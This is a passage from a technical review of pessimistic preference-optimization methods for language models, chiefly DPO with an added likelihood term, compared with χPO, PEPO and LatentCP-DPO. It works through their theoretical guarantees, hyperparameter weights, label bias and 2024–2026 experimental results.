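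Explicit reward models make the convexity condition easier to meet. A finite list of models is not convex, but averaging their scores can extend the family to every weighted average without training another network. The language model must still be able to represent the optimal policy for the chosen average. The method also takes more computation than DPO+NLL because it requires training several reward models and scoring the responses with each.

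Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, kept the worst-case reward but replaced the KL penalty with a weighted entropy,

−Σ w(y)·π(y|x)·log π(y|x),

which the learner tries to keep high. The weight w(y) can differ between responses. For a given reward model, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x,y) = β·w(y)·(1 + log π(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

If the baseline consists of preferred responses, the value gap contains −β·w(y⁺)·log π(y⁺|x), a weighted NLL term. Setting w(y) to the inverse of the response's length gives the length-normalized likelihood loss that Pang and colleagues had used without deriving it from pessimism. But reducing the maximin problem to a single loss requires exchanging the maximum and minimum, so the convexity objection still applies when the reward model is a neural network. Rashidinejad and Tian also adjust preference labels during training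 to protect good responses that lost a comparison by chance, which the NLL term does not do.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic by fine-tuning it to lower the scores of policies that exploit its errors. The method then optimizes a policy against this reward model without a KL penalty. In summarization experiments, the resulting policies performed well despite being far from the data distribution. The method again requires the separate reward model and adversarial training that the NLL term was meant to replace.

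### An ensemble of policies trained on separate data

χPO's penalty measures uncertainty correctly only if π_ref generated the data, which is not the case for datasets such as UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues show what can go wrong in a bandit with three arms. The best arm makes up 93% of the data but has a reference probability of only 0.00025. χPO treats its high estimated reward as unreliable and chooses a worse arm, even though the best arm has the most data.

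Their alternative, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between policies. It splits the pairs into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. Each response then receives the lowest implicit reward that any member of the ensemble gives it, after an adjustment that puts the members on a common scale. The KL-penalized policy for this worst-case reward has a simple form:

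π_out(y|x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x)·exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)),

where π_ℓ is the policy trained on subset ℓ and ζ_ℓ(x) is the adjustment.

Suppose two members give three responses these probabilities, and ignore the adjustment:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Minimum | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Averaging the members would give b a probability of 0.35. PEPO gives it only 0.2 because the first member considers it unlikely.

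The normalizer is again a sum over all possible responses, but one can sample from π_out without computing it. In this example, one draws a response from the first member and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. This procedure accepts response a half the time and response b every time. It needs more draws to produce a sample when the members disagree more.

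Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for the tabular setting, which has a finite number of prompts |X| and responses |A| and a separate probability for each combination. Leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of r_max, the loss on the KL-penalized objective is at most of order

√(C̄_cp·e^(r_max)·|X|·|A|²/N),

where C̄_cp now measures coverage by the distribution that generated the data. The learner does not need to know this distribution or the value of C̄_cp. A second bound shrinks as 1/(βN), but it depends on the largest probability ratio instead of the average.

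PEPO improves on DPO+NLL in a different way from χPO, through a better dependence on coverage when C̄_cp is unknown. DPO+NLL's guarantee already holds in the tabular setting, because the set of all bounded reward tables is convex. DPO+NLL also doesn't need the probabilities of the data-generating distribution, contrary to what Barla and colleagues suggest. Its NLL term uses only samples of preferred responses, and its theorem allows the data to come from a distribution other than π_ref. When the baseline is the data distribution, the square of DPO+NLL's error-based coefficient is at most C̄_cp, so the number of pairs it needs is proportional to C̄_cp². Barla and colleagues calculate C̄_cp⁴ because they treat that coefficient as if it were a ratio of probabilities. The number of pairs PEPO needs grows only in proportion to C̄_cp.

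The tabular bound is not very informative for language models. If every prompt in the dataset is different, |X| is at least N and the bound never shrinks as N grows. The theorem also requires more members than the experiments used. For one prompt with four possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 21. With three members, the proof allows a 42% chance of failure for a single comparison.

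The proof that the worst-case reward is pessimistic also has a gap. If a beats b in three of four comparisons, the modified loss lowers a's estimated chance of winning from 75% to 50%. This raises b's from 25% to 50%, but the proof treats both new estimates as cautious. Taking the minimum over members can correct this when they disagree, but not when they all make the same estimate.

### What PEPO costs and how it performed

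In their language-model experiments, Barla and colleagues trained the members as low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a shared network. They trained each member on only part of the data, so training takes about as much total computation as one DPO run. With four members on four processors, a pass through the data with an 8-billion-parameter model took 0.9 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for a single model on one processor.

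Generation takes more computation. As training continued, the members agreed so rarely that exact sampling often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Generating and judging answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 took about 80 hours on one A100 processor. Most of the experiments therefore take the minimum separately for each token, which reduced the time to 1.25 hours. Barla and colleagues relate this version's loss to its estimation error, but they do not prove how fast that error shrinks. PEPO also produces a rule for combining several models rather than a single set of weights, so its output is hard to use as the starting point for further training.

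On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for the first few passes and then fell sharply, while with a large enough ensemble, PEPO's rose and then levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not help, because the best answers came from checkpoints with a higher loss. At each method's best checkpoint, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% using Llama 8B and 87.2% using Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. PEPO also beat a version of DPO with an added likelihood loss, though that loss trained the model to imitate rejected responses as well as preferred ones.

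Each result comes from a single training run, and the reported errors reflect only variation between prompts. Larger ensembles sometimes did worse because each member had less data. Changing how the DPO loss was modified made little difference, so any benefit probably comes from combining the members.

### Conformal sets for reward gaps

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the likelihood-based uncertainty set with one built by conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses a separate calibration sample to construct sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, even if the predictor is inaccurate.

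LatentCP-DPO first trains an ordinary DPO policy, the pilot, on part of the labelled data. It then computes the pilot's probability for each observed outcome in the calibration data and sets a threshold that all but a fraction γ of these probabilities should meet. The prediction set for a pair of responses contains every outcome whose probability meets the threshold. With a threshold of 30%, the set contains only a win for response *a* if the pilot's probability that *a* beats *b* is 90%, and both outcomes if it is 55%.

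The next step converts prediction sets into sets of reward gaps, using a second error level α that is larger than γ. The uncertainty set contains every gap that gives the predicted outcomes a probability of at least 1 − γ/α. For γ = 0.02 and α = 0.2, this probability is 90%, so a predicted win for a means a reward gap of at least 2.2. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and new comparisons resemble the calibration data, the true gap lies in the set for at least 80% of comparisons. This follows from Markov's inequality, because if outcomes fall outside their prediction sets at most 2% of the time on average, the chance of this happening can exceed 10% for at most a fifth of comparisons.

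The final policy maximizes its worst-case expected log-likelihood over these sets, using new prompts and responses that need no preference labels. Let z be its implicit reward margin in favour of a. If the prediction set contains only a win for a and z is positive, the objective is

(1 − γ/α)·log σ(z) + (γ/α)·log σ(−z).

This is DPO with label smoothing, which treats the label as wrong with probability γ/α. In the example, the best margin is finite and corresponds to a 90% chance that a wins. If the set contains both outcomes, the best margin is zero.

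The method doesn't need convexity because it computes the worst case separately for each comparison instead of finding one reward model that is worst overall. But its adversary can only make the policy's predictions about preferences look worse, so it can't lower the reward of an unseen response that the policy has started to give. For pairs, the objective depends only on z, so, like the DPO loss, it can improve while both responses become less likely.

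Because of this weakness, the guarantee requires much more than single-policy coverage. Its coverage coefficient takes the worst case over all policies in the class and includes each policy's own responses. In return, the policy class does not have to contain the optimal policy exactly, since the bound includes a separate term for approximation error.

Another term remains however many unlabelled prompts the learner adds. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that for some problems the loss on the KL-penalized objective has a lower bound proportional to

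d/n + (1 − 2γ/α)²·(γ + 1/m),

where d measures the complexity of the policy class, n is the number of unlabelled prompts and m is the size of the calibration sample. This result requires γ to be less than α/2. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. Their synthetic experiments with known rewards show the same pattern, with a loss that falls at first and then levels off above zero. In the theorem for DPO+NLL, by contrast, the pessimistic weight η shrinks as the dataset grows, so the bias disappears.

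In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-8B learned from rankings of six responses. Its pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. At the same target coverage, its prediction sets for rankings were on average 2.8% smaller than DPO's. Both results measure how well the model predicts preferences, not the quality of its responses. The experiment used γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3. With pairs instead of rankings, those values would make a margin of zero optimal for every comparison, so the policy would learn no preferences.

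The methods compare as follows, with costs measured against plain DPO:

| Method | Form of pessimism | Coverage needed | Model-class condition | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO+NLL | Likelihood term derived from a worst-case reward | Single-policy, plus the baseline | Convex-like reward class containing the true reward | Almost none |
| χPO | χ² penalty, through a new link function | Single-policy, with data from π_ref | Contains the penalized optimum; bounded implicit rewards | Almost none |
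| Reward distillation | Worst case over explicit reward models | Single-policy | Convexity | Training and running several reward models |
| Weighted-entropy robust rewards | Weighted likelihood term derived from a worst-case reward | Single-policy | Convex-like reward class for the single-loss version | Almost none |
| PEPO | Minimum over policies trained on separate data | Single-policy | Tabular | Running every member for each token |
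| LatentCP-DPO | Worst case over conformal sets of reward gaps | All policies in the class | Bounded reward gaps; limited complexity | A pilot policy, calibration labels and additional prompts |

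## Where training departs from the theorem

The guarantee for DPO+NLL holds for the exact solution when both weights are set by formula, the baseline is known and rewards lie in a fixed range. Actual training differs on each of these points, and it also uses neural networks, whose reward classes are not convex.

### The weight on the likelihood term

For 60,000 pairs, with r_max = 1 and ι = 10, the theorem sets β to about 0.004 and η to about 0.014. The NLL term's weight, ηβ, is then about 0.00006.

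Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005 in both main experiments, one with a Mistral model and one with a Gemma model. They chose this value by comparing validation losses rather than calculating it from the formula. Their β is less clear, because the paper's list of remaining settings omits it. The list does include an "eta" of 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Gemma, and the paper cites the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's collection of training recipes, as the source of the listed settings.

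This "eta" is probably a misprint for β. A reply in eengad's *Question*, a discussion thread about another model, gives β = 0.01 for the handbook's original recipe and suggests 0.05 for the newer one. lewtun's *gemma-7b-dpo-full-mix1-beta-0.05*, a handbook model trained on the same dataset as the Gemma experiment, also has 0.05 in its name. But ZHLiu627's *zephyr-7b-rdpo-full-eta0.005-beta0.1*, an upload that appears to belong to the project, has β = 0.1 in its name.

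Many recipes use a much larger weight. Swift, a training framework, mixes the SFT loss into DPO "for stable training", with a default weight of 1 and β = 0.1. A later version of Swift's documentation describes the mixture as optional and again cites stability. A recipe in *dpo trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL library, weights the DPO loss at 0.8, a second preference loss at 0.2 and the SFT loss at 1.0.

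A weight of 1 can mean very different things, depending on whether the code sums a response's log-probability over its tokens or averages it. The theory uses the sum. Averaging over 100 tokens therefore turns a weight of 1 into 0.01:

| Setting | β | η | NLL weight ηβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, 60,000 pairs | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.00006 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral, if "eta" is β | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
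| Liu and colleagues, Gemma, if "eta" is β | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| Uploaded model with β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Weight of 1, averaged over 100 tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weight of 1, summed over tokens | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

The fifth row corresponds to the loss of Pang and colleagues for a 100-token solution. Its weight is about 170 times the theorem's, and the last row's weight is about 17,000 times the theorem's.

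The Mistral setting is close to the theorem's weight, but this depends on the illustrative values chosen for r_max and ι. With r_max = 5, the theorem's η would be about 0.000009.

### From pessimism to imitation

The DPO+NLL loss corresponds to a worst-case problem for any positive η, provided that the reward class is convex. But at η = 10, the worst-case reward can raise the average preference loss by up to 1 to reduce the policy's improvement by 0.1. For comparison, a reward that scores every response equally has an average loss of only 0.69.

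Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a and b, which the reference policy gives equally often. The true reward of a is higher by 1, so a wins 73% of comparisons. With unlimited comparisons and β = 0.1, the solutions are:

| η | Reward gap in the worst-case model | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.98 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 99.98% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 90.6% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 75.1% |

As η grows, the policy approaches the one ordinary SFT on the winners would produce, which matches the distribution of preferred responses and outputs b 27% of the time. At η = 10, the learned policy loses a quarter of the available reward even though the data leave no doubt about which response is better.

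The guarantee becomes uninformative well before this point. With r_max = 1 and C = 1, the coverage term in the proof is about 0.35 at the theorem's η, 2.4 at η = 0.1 and 240 at η = 10, but no policy can lose more than 1. A method with a large weight may still work well, especially when the preferred responses are good enough to imitate, but that success doesn't follow from the theorem.

### A baseline chosen by the labels

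In the theorem, π_base is a fixed distribution and the learner can compute its average reward exactly. In practice, the NLL term averages over the N preferred responses in the dataset. The preference loss fits the same labels that determine which responses are preferred.

Reusing the labels adds little statistical error if the rewards are bounded. With enough pairs, the sample average of the baseline's reward is close to its true average for every reward model in the class at once, including any chosen using those labels. For 60,000 pairs, r_max = 1 and ι = 10, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the extra loss at about 0.06. The theorem omits this term, which shrinks at the same 1/√N rate as the rest of the bound.

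Wrong labels are more troublesome because both losses push the policy toward the wrong response. If the policy still correctly favours the better response by a margin of 3 on a mislabelled pair, the DPO gradient has a coefficient of 0.95 on the wrong response. The NLL term adds 0.005 to this when η = 0.005, but 10 when η = 10. Once the policy has learned the wrong label, the DPO part shrinks and the NLL part remains.

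In the preference loss, correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one because they all help fit the same reward, but imitation reproduces mistakes in proportion to their frequency. In the example with a and b, b wins 27% of comparisons. Those wins hardly affect the policy at η = 0.014, but they largely determine how often it produces b at η = 10.

A correct label can also favour a poor response when the alternative is worse. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, describe likelihood terms as imitating a policy "of a reasonable quality". The winners of comparisons between poor responses may not meet that condition. The theorem does not require a good baseline because its η shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. With a fixed weight, the pull towards poor winners persists however large the dataset is.

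### Rewards without a limit

The theorem limits rewards to the range from 0 to r_max, but a language model's implicit reward has no such limit. It depends on the logarithm of a probability, which can fall without bound as the probability approaches zero.

Widening the margin on a pair with a single label always lowers the DPO loss. The NLL term does not stop the margin from growing, because it sets no lower bound on the probability of the rejected response.

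Model cards on Hugging Face show how large the margins become under plain DPO. They report averages over held-out pairs:

| Model card | Average margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2* | 3.80 | 78% | 0.75 |
| Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2* | 4.11 | 77% | 0.79 |
| Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* | 0.66 | 74% | 0.55 |

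The first two losses exceed 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score. Both models rank most pairs correctly, but they misrank the rest by margins large enough to push the average loss above that level. In the second run, preferred responses have an average implicit reward of −3.22. With β = 0.2, this means they became about 10 million times less likely on geometric average.

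An average margin of 3.80 requires r_max to be at least 3.80, and probably much more, because some margins are larger than the average. Even r_max = 3.80 would raise the bound for 60,000 pairs from 0.69 to about 100, with C = 1 and ι = 10. It would also reduce the theorem's η from 0.014 to about 0.0001.

Some methods change the preference loss so that it has a finite target. In *SPO*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues replace DPO's log-sigmoid with the SiLU function, z·σ(z), which has its minimum at about z = −1.28. This removes the incentive to widen the gap indefinitely, but it also changes the Bradley–Terry likelihood from which Liu and colleagues derived their loss.

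Agarwal and colleagues avoid DPO's change of variables in their analysis, but they still have to assume that the log-probabilities of all responses lie within a fixed range under every policy in the class. A single long response with a log-probability of −500 makes that range very wide, which weakens the bound for the logistic loss.

### Stopping before the minimum

Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model for one pass through the data (roughly 470 updates) and the Gemma model for two (roughly 110 updates), with 128 pairs per update. The theorem concerns the exact solution, and small weights make that solution hard to approach.

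Suppose training ends with a total loss ε above the minimum. Under the convexity condition, the identity behind the closed-form solution gives

KL(π̂‖π) ≤ ε/(ηβ),

where π̂ is the exact solution and π is the trained policy. With the theorem's weight of 0.00006, an excess loss of only 0.001 allows a divergence of up to 17. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 would require an excess of no more than 0.000006, which is unrealistic for a few hundred noisy updates. A weight of 0.01 would need only an excess of 0.001. The weights that give the best statistical guarantee thus leave the policy poorly determined by a nearly minimal loss.

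Stopping training early also acts as a regularizer because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it effectively limits how far gradient descent can move the weights from their starting point. They similarly treat an added likelihood loss as restricting the set of policies the learner can choose. Their bound applies to policies that only approximately minimize the preference loss, and it involves no adversary. It requires the restricted set to contain the target policy and the data to cover that policy. Pessimism about rewards is therefore only one possible reason a DPO+NLL run might avoid overoptimization.

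After brief training, the loss can also be low while the policy still ranks the responses wrongly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* describes DPO as margin ranking with targets that can be negative. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response −50, and training moves them to −57 and −52. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.5 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, but the policy is still about 150 times more likely to give the rejected response. More training could reverse this ranking.

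### Averaging over tokens

The derivation produces the log-probability of the whole preferred response. If the code instead divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, |y⁺|, and gives the result a weight α, the value of η for that response becomes

α/(β|y⁺|).

A preferred response of 50 tokens then gets ten times as much pessimism as one of 500 tokens, although the theory gives no reason to think that rewards are more uncertain for prompts with short answers.

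Dividing the loss by response length is equivalent to changing the baseline. If a prompt has preferred responses of 50 and 200 tokens equally often, the equivalent baseline gives the shorter one 80% of the time. Prompts with shorter preferred responses also count for more in the adversary's objective. The new loss still has a worst-case derivation under the convexity condition, but for a different baseline and mixture of prompts. Rashidinejad and Tian instead derived a length-normalized likelihood by changing the penalty on the policy, which also changes the preference loss.

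Averaging over all the tokens in a large batch divides every response's log-probability by the same number, so it reduces the overall weight without favouring short responses.

Some methods, such as SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, also average the log-probabilities inside the preference loss. Agarwal and colleagues found no straightforward way to include this step in their analysis, because it changes the relation between rewards and policies. Descriptions of published settings don't always specify the kind of averaging. For example, in *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo-avg*, ZHLiu627 describes a baseline for the DPO+NLL experiments as using "the average loss", without saying what the average is taken over.

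### Errors that more data cannot remove

The guarantee covers uncertainty from having too few comparisons and assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward. If the labels consistently reflect something else, the learner will eventually become confident in the wrong reward.

Suppose a concise answer has a true reward of 1 and a padded answer 0.8, but labellers add 0.5 for length. The padded answer has an apparent reward of 1.3 and wins 57% of comparisons. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the apparent reward produces the padded answer 95% of the time. More comparisons make the estimate of 1.3 more precise but don't remove the error. The NLL term doesn't correct it either, because most of the preferred responses are padded.

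In general, let b(x,y) be the labellers' bias, the difference between the apparent and true rewards. If the apparent reward satisfies the theorem's assumptions, the theorem limits the loss measured by that reward. The loss in true reward contains the additional term

E_π̂[b] − E_cp[b],

where the averages are over the responses of the learned policy and the comparison policy. This term measures how much more the learned policy benefits from the bias, and it need not shrink as N grows. Pessimism may reduce it when the biased responses are rare in the data. In the example, they are common and often win, so pessimism has no reason to avoid them.

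Random labelling mistakes can violate the preference model even when they favour neither response. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random, and responses a, b and c have true rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing a with b gives a reward gap of about 1.1, and so does comparing b with c. Comparing a with c gives about 1.8 rather than the sum of those gaps, 2.2, so no single set of rewards fits all three comparisons. The *dpo trainer* page lists a "robust" loss that corrects for a chosen probability of flipped labels. This correction suits random flips but can't identify a bias that all the labellers share.

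### What the pairs cover

A preference dataset alone is not enough to compute the coverage coefficient C, because the definition of C contains the unknown true reward. The origin of the responses gives only indirect evidence about C.

In the Mistral experiment, the reference policy was trained on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which draws on a varied pool of models. The theorem allows this mismatch. A pool that includes strong models is likely to provide good answers to many ordinary prompts, but its best answer to a difficult prompt may still be poor, and the theorem guarantees only that the trained policy will match policies that the data cover.

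Because any dataset omits most possible responses, coverage also depends on how well the reward model generalizes between prompts and between differently worded answers. C can be small if the model learns from a comparison about one arithmetic problem to recognize correct reasoning in others. But if it learns to recognize a style that happens to accompany correct reasoning, it can fit the pairs well and still make large errors on new responses.

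Fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses can correct such errors directly. Kim and colleagues show that they can also improve coverage from round to round, even without an added exploration bonus. But the first batch of responses must still contain some information about the target. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results showing that online learners can also need an enormous number of samples if the initial policy is very unlikely to give the best response.

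Fixed data can work better if the comparisons are chosen carefully. For policies based on linear scores, Kim and colleagues design a sampling distribution before training so that the pairs provide information about all the relevant features. Combining these pairs with responses from the current policy removes the dependence on the initial policy's coverage and guarantees convergence in two rounds. The design requires the features to be known in advance, which isn't the case when a language model is still learning them.

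Collecting new data each round also changes the problem that DPO+NLL solves. Given the policy that produced it, a single new batch can satisfy the theorem's requirement of independent pairs. But its preferred responses are the winners among that policy's own answers, so the baseline changes every round. If training also resets the reference policy, as Pang and colleagues did, the KL penalty no longer keeps the final policy close to the original model.

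The benefit of new comparisons depends on who labels them. Kim and colleagues assume that labels follow the true preference probabilities exactly, and they warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can cause overfitting. In the example with padded answers, one round of optimization raises the odds of the padded answer from even to 20 to 1. If the next round starts from that policy and the labels have the same bias, the odds rise to about 400 to 1.

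## What experiments show, 2024 to 2026

The guarantee for DPO+NLL does not cover actual training runs, so the case for using the loss on language models depends on experiments. Most direct comparisons favour DPO+NLL over DPO, but the differences are often small, and many of the results could also have simpler explanations than pessimism.

### Two chat models

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with both DPO and DPO+NLL. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma model on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a much smaller mixture of public preference datasets.

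For the first comparison, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 200 held-out prompts, shown in random order. Liu and colleagues discarded "undesired annotations" and kept 150 judgements for each model. DPO+NLL beat DPO in 56.0% of them with the Mistral model and 54.0% with the Gemma model. The standard error with 150 judgements is about 4 points, so these results are only about 1.5 and 1 standard errors above an even split. Pooling them gives a win rate of 55% over 300 judgements, about 1.7 standard errors above an even split.

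They also used two standard benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a preview version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers that GPT-4 preview wrote itself. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
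|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Reference | 5.088 | 7.19% | 4.69% |
| Mistral | DPO | 7.278 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Mistral | DPO+NLL | 7.381 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma | Reference | 7.266 | 8.35% | 4.61% |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.688 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
| Gemma | DPO+NLL | 7.916 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

DPO+NLL scores higher than DPO in every comparison, but DPO alone accounts for most of the improvement over the reference model. On AlpacaEval, the two Gemma models are nearly tied. The largest difference, in the Mistral model's raw win rate, is 3.7 points, or about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two win rates as independent.

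These standard errors reflect only the choice of test prompts. Training runs also vary, and the listed settings include only one random seed, 42, for each model. The table's DPO-trained Mistral model has a length-controlled win rate of 21.15%, while the officially released model, also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, has 13.20%. This 8-point difference, presumably due to training settings, is almost four times the gain from adding the NLL term.

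The comparison also gave DPO+NLL an extra setting to tune, η, which Liu and colleagues chose by its results on held-out data. They kept β and the other settings the same for both methods. This isolates the effect of adding the term at those settings, but it doesn't test whether DPO would have done as well with a better β or a shorter run.

### Mathematics, reasoning and code

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the Gemma model on mathematics, science questions and short Python programs (MBPP), without worked examples or step-by-step prompting:

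| Benchmark | Reference | DPO | DPO+NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP, extended tests | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The NLL term helped on three benchmarks and made almost no difference on the other two. The 4.6-point gain on GSM8K is more than twice its standard error, given the test set's 1,319 problems.

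This experiment used different training code, which averaged the NLL over each response's tokens and weighted it by 0.2. The settings again list an "eta", of 0.5. If this "eta" is actually β, then η is 0.004 for a preferred response of 100 tokens, close to the 0.005 in the chat experiments.

The GSM8K result is weak evidence that the NLL term protects against overoptimization. DPO alone barely changed accuracy, so adding the NLL term improved on the reference model rather than preventing a decline. Learning directly from good answers could explain that gain. Pang and colleagues had found a larger gain from the NLL term on GSM8K, using preferred solutions whose final answers were known to be correct.

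### Bandits and multiple-choice questions

Mei and colleagues tested their version of the loss on two small artificial problems with known rewards. One was a bandit with ten arms, whose rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The other had 50 possible actions and a reward that was linear in ten features. The reference policy generated the data and also served as the calibration policy, so the likelihood term trained the policy to imitate the reference policy instead of the preferred responses. Averaged over 50 runs, their method had a consistently smaller loss than maximum likelihood without the extra term.

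Imitating good responses cannot explain this result for the ten-armed bandit, because the reference policy was random and contained no information about which arms were good. However, the result doesn't show that the supervised term protects against poor coverage. The reference policy gave every arm a probability of at least 3.9%, so the data covered all policies fairly well.

A two-armed version shows why the term can help anyway. Suppose the reference policy chooses the arms equally often and β = 1, as in these experiments. An arm's negative log-likelihood then equals the preference loss for a comparison it won. With α = 1, the likelihood term has the same effect as adding half a win for each arm to the data. If arm a has won two comparisons out of two, maximum likelihood puts its win probability at 100%, while the regularized estimate is 2.5/3, or 83%. This is ordinary statistical smoothing,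 which helps with small samples whether or not we call it pessimism.

For their language-model experiments, Mei and colleagues paired the correct answer to each ARC-Challenge training question with each of the three wrong answers. The likelihood term trained the model to imitate the correct answers. They trained Flan-T5-XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models for 3,000 steps, and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. The baselines were DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. After tuning all three methods on validation data, they found that theirs performed best on all three models.

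This experiment tracks true quality during training instead of only comparing final models. DPO's accuracy fell substantially after 1,000 steps, while training with the combined loss maintained accuracy. This is direct evidence that the combined loss can prevent the kind of decline associated with overoptimization.

In this experiment, each answer is a single letter and the pairs compare the correct letter with every wrong one, so the missing outputs are mostly ones other than the four choices. DPO can rank the correct letter first among the four while shifting probability to those other outputs. Training on the correct letter stops this, but it is also ordinary supervised learning on the right answer. Without a baseline trained only on the correct answers, the experiment can't show how much the preference loss or pessimism contributed.

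Mei and colleagues also report an online experiment, which shows that a small benchmark gain is weak evidence for the theory. They used the same Mistral reference model and UltraFeedback, but reversed the sign of the likelihood term and applied it to rejected answers, pushing the policy away from them. In theory, this version is optimistic. After the first round, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 22.53%, compared with 20.53% for iterative DPO. This gain is about as large as the one Liu and colleagues obtained with the pessimistic sign. By the third round it had disappeared, with 22.15% for the optimistic method and 22.19% for DPO. The comparison also favours the optimistic method, because Mei and colleagues took the DPO results from another paper, while for their own method they tried two ways of ranking new answers and reported the better one.

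### Likelihood as a measure of overoptimization

Liu and colleagues also cite the likelihood of preferred responses as evidence. In both chat experiments, this likelihood fell during DPO training and was notably higher with the NLL term. Because they attribute the fall to overoptimization, they conclude that DPO+NLL alleviates the problem.

The supervised loss directly rewards a higher likelihood of preferred responses, so one would expect that likelihood to rise whether or not the answers improve. A falling likelihood does not always mean that training has gone wrong, as Song and colleagues showed with their three-response example.

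Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested how likelihood relates to quality. They trained Cohere's 7 and 35 billion parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC-HF's, with six settings for each method. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of over 100,000. During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of preferred responses in held-out data. They measured quality on 433 separate prompts, using a private reward model to estimate the chance that the trained model's answer would beat another model's.

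Quality was often highest at an intermediate likelihood, so a higher likelihood didn't reliably mean better answers. A wider margin between preferred and rejected responses didn't guarantee them either. A quadratic curve predicted the chance of beating GPT-3.5 Turbo from likelihood with about 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. A quadratic never fits worse than a straight line, but a reduction of this size suggests that the relationship is curved.

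One reason may be that the likelihood of preferred responses partly reflects how far training has progressed. Early on, these responses are still likely, but the policy has learned little from the comparisons. Their likelihood falls as the policy improves, and if training continues too long, quality falls as well. A moderate decline in likelihood therefore accompanies useful learning, but a very large one can be a sign of overtraining, much like a large distance from the reference policy in earlier studies.

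Shi and colleagues also added the NLL term to DPO, using four weights at each of three values of β. Where the term had little effect on the likelihood, it also had little effect on answer quality. The larger model gave similar results on the private dataset. They conclude that the term can control the likelihood, but that raising it too far can still make the answers worse.

The best likelihood for preferred responses also depends on the task. Models that gave these responses a higher likelihood answered factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA more accurately. In open-ended generation, a slightly lower likelihood came with more varied and often better outputs. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found a clear gain on GSM8K but almost none on AlpacaEval with the Gemma model.

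Shi and colleagues propose the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens as an alternative warning sign. During DPO and IPO training, this entropy first rose as probability spread from the tokens of preferred responses to other plausible tokens. It later fell as the model began to favour some of those other tokens too strongly. Quality often peaked when the entropy did. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising while the total probability of the ten tokens fell, which made outputs more random. Shi and colleagues suggest using these signals to decide when to stop training or how to adjust the weight on the NLL term.

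These results are mostly correlations across methods, settings and training times, and the judge is itself a learned reward model. They show that likelihood can't stand in for quality, but they don't identify the best weight for a new model. A more direct test would compare the two losses at equal distances from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used that distance to show that IPO and SLiC, like DPO, overoptimize, and the trends were consistent across their three model sizes.

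### Where the lost probability goes

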